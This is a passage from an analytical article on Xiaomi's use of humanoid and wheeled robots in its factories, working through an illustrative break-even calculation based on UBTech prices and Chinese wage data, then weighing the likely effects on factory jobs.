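Some companies keep the humanoid's arms, hands and learned control but put them on a wheeled base. Such a robot cannot climb stairs, but car factories mostly have flat floors. It stays upright when it stops, and the base has room for a heavy battery. Hexagon Robotics' AEON and AgiBot's A2-W are built this way. AgiBot reports that its G2, another wheeled model, is doing production work on an electronics line at the manufacturer Longcheer.

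Xiaomi also uses wheeled robots, including the one that cleared up fallen covers in November and the one that tidied staff apartments. Its legged robots have done little in the factory that required legs. They stood still in March, and in November they leaned over boxes and walked to a charger. A wheeled robot with a flexible waist could lean over the boxes and reach the charger too. Legs would be worth their cost at a station where a wheeled base does not fit or the robot has to step over something, but Xiaomi has not identified one. It also does not appear to have tested legs against wheels at the same station.

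### An illustrative break-even

Xiaomi publishes no costs for its robots, so this example is only illustrative. It uses UBTech's prices and national wage figures.

UBTech's revenue from full-size humanoids and related services was 590.3 million yuan in the first half of 2026. KrASIA's *UBTech’s full-size humanoid robot revenue jumps 1,445% in H1 2026* gives sales of 921 units, so average revenue per robot was about 641,000 yuan. The 2025 average was about 760,000 yuan, based on the revenue and sales in the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (2026).

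A much lower price appeared in early December. 中财网's *优必选Walker S3降价至18万 机器人量产拐点加速* (2026) reports that UBTech's new Walker S3 starts at 180,000 yuan, about half the price of the S2. The S2 would then cost about 360,000 yuan, far below the average of 641,000, so services and extra equipment may make up much of what customers pay. A working S3 could likewise cost a factory well over 180,000 yuan.

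Production workers in larger companies earned an average of 80,739 yuan a year, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Average Annual Wages of Employees in Urban Units in 2025*.

The example also rests on four assumptions:

- The robot lasts five years.
- Upkeep costs 10% of the purchase price each year.
- The robot works both of the factory's daily shifts.
- On each shift, one person watches ten robots.

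The table assumes a robot produces either 50% as much as a person, the top of Tam's range for the Walker S2, or 80%, UBTech's goal for 2027. A robot working two shifts replaces one worker at 50% and 1.6 at 80%.

| Yuan per year | Robot at 641,000 yuan | Robot at 180,000 yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase, spread over five years | 128,200 | 36,000 |
| Upkeep | 64,100 | 18,000 |
| Standby supervision | 16,200 | 16,200 |
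| Total cost | 208,500 | 70,200 |
| Result at 50% output (81,000 in wages replaced) | −127,500 | +10,800 |
| Result at 80% output (129,600 in wages replaced) | −78,900 | +59,400 |

At the average price of early 2026, the robot loses money even if it reaches UBTech's goal for 2027. A MERICS report quoted by Chan likewise found humanoids "far too expensive for widespread deployment". At 180,000 yuan, the robot pays for itself at either level, though only barely at 50%.

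The highest price at which a robot breaks even follows from the same assumptions. Let *P* be the price, *W* a worker's yearly wage and *r* the robot's output relative to a person's:

0.3P + 0.2W = 2rW, so P = (2r − 0.2)W/0.3

With a wage of 81,000 yuan, the limit is 216,000 yuan at 50% output and 378,000 at 80%, and it rises in proportion to the wage. Trading Economics' *wages in manufacturing* gives an average of 113,594 yuan for Chinese manufacturing as a whole. This may be closer to what Xiaomi spends on each worker, because employers also pay social insurance and Beijing is an expensive city. At that wage, the limits are about 300,000 and 530,000 yuan, still below 641,000.

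Supervision can easily cancel the savings. If every pair of robots had its own safety operator, as in Xiaomi's November shift, supervision across both daily shifts would cost 81,000 yuan per robot each year. At 50% output, that equals all the wages the robot replaces, so even a free robot would lose money once it needed repairs. At 80%, 48,600 yuan of the savings would remain, slightly less than the cost of buying and maintaining the cheaper robot.

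The five-year life is also uncertain. 快科技's *优必选发布全新一代人形机器人Walker S3* (2026) reports UBTech's claims that the S3 works for up to eight hours at a time and its battery lasts 3,000 charging cycles. Two cycles a day for 300 days a year would use those up in five years. The hands may not last as long. If the whole robot wore out after two years, the cheaper model would lose 43,200 yuan a year at 50% output and gain only 5,400 yuan a year at 80%.

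Xiaomi would at least avoid paying another company's profit margin. UBTech's gross margin across all its products was 44.7%, and if its humanoids earned the same margin, each one cost about 354,000 yuan to supply. A robot at that cost would pay for itself at 80% output but not at 50%. The 354,000 yuan excludes most of the cost of developing the robot, which Xiaomi has to bear itself.

Jiao Jichao, who leads UBTech's humanoid research, told the Chinese business outlet Yicai in August that such calculations mean little for now, because nobody had yet deployed fully autonomous, reliable and long-running robots on a large scale. That is a good reason to doubt the precision of any estimate, but a factory manager still has to make one before buying.

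Xiaomi could afford to put hundreds of robots to work even if they cost more than the people they replaced, so Lei's forecast could come true without any savings. At 641,000 yuan each, the 200 robots in the earlier example would cost about 128 million yuan, or 0.4% of what the company spent on research in 2025.

### Effects on workers

Xiaomi does not appear to have linked any job losses to its humanoids. Its full-time staff fell by 3,722 to 52,509 in the year to 30 September 2026, according to 杨's article for Zhidongxi. But 1,686 of the lost jobs were in research and development, and a few trial robots could not explain a decline this large. Falling revenue is a likelier cause.

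The break-even example gives a rough idea of how a successful rollout would affect jobs. Ten robots working two shifts at 50% of a worker's output would replace ten workers and need two supervisors, a net loss of eight jobs. At 80%, they would replace 16 workers, a net loss of 14. Repairing the robots would create some work, but probably much less than they would remove.

Robot makers reply that factories struggle to fill these jobs anyway. Tam told Yicai that UBTech had surveyed nearly 1,000 factories before choosing three kinds of work: loading machines, sorting, and stacking or unstacking boxes. These jobs are so repetitive that few young people want them and many workers soon leave. UBTech stands to gain from this claim, but Chan also names an ageing population and rising labour costs as reasons for China's interest in humanoids. No public evidence shows that Xiaomi has had trouble hiring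 people to load nuts.

High turnover would also let a factory cut jobs without dismissing anyone. If a quarter of the workers at a group of stations left each year, the factory could replace half of them with robots in about two years by not filling the vacancies. The losses would fall on people who would otherwise have been hired, whom layoff counts don't include.

The Chinese government encourages companies to use AI in factories, and its plan for 2026 to 2030 supports the development of humanoids. In 2025 the government also warned of a possible bubble, because commercial uses lagged behind the number of companies building the robots. The effect on factory jobs was probably still small at the start of 2026. Marco Wang of the market research firm Interact Analysis told the Financial Times in January that most of China's humanoid deployments were in government-sponsored research centres.
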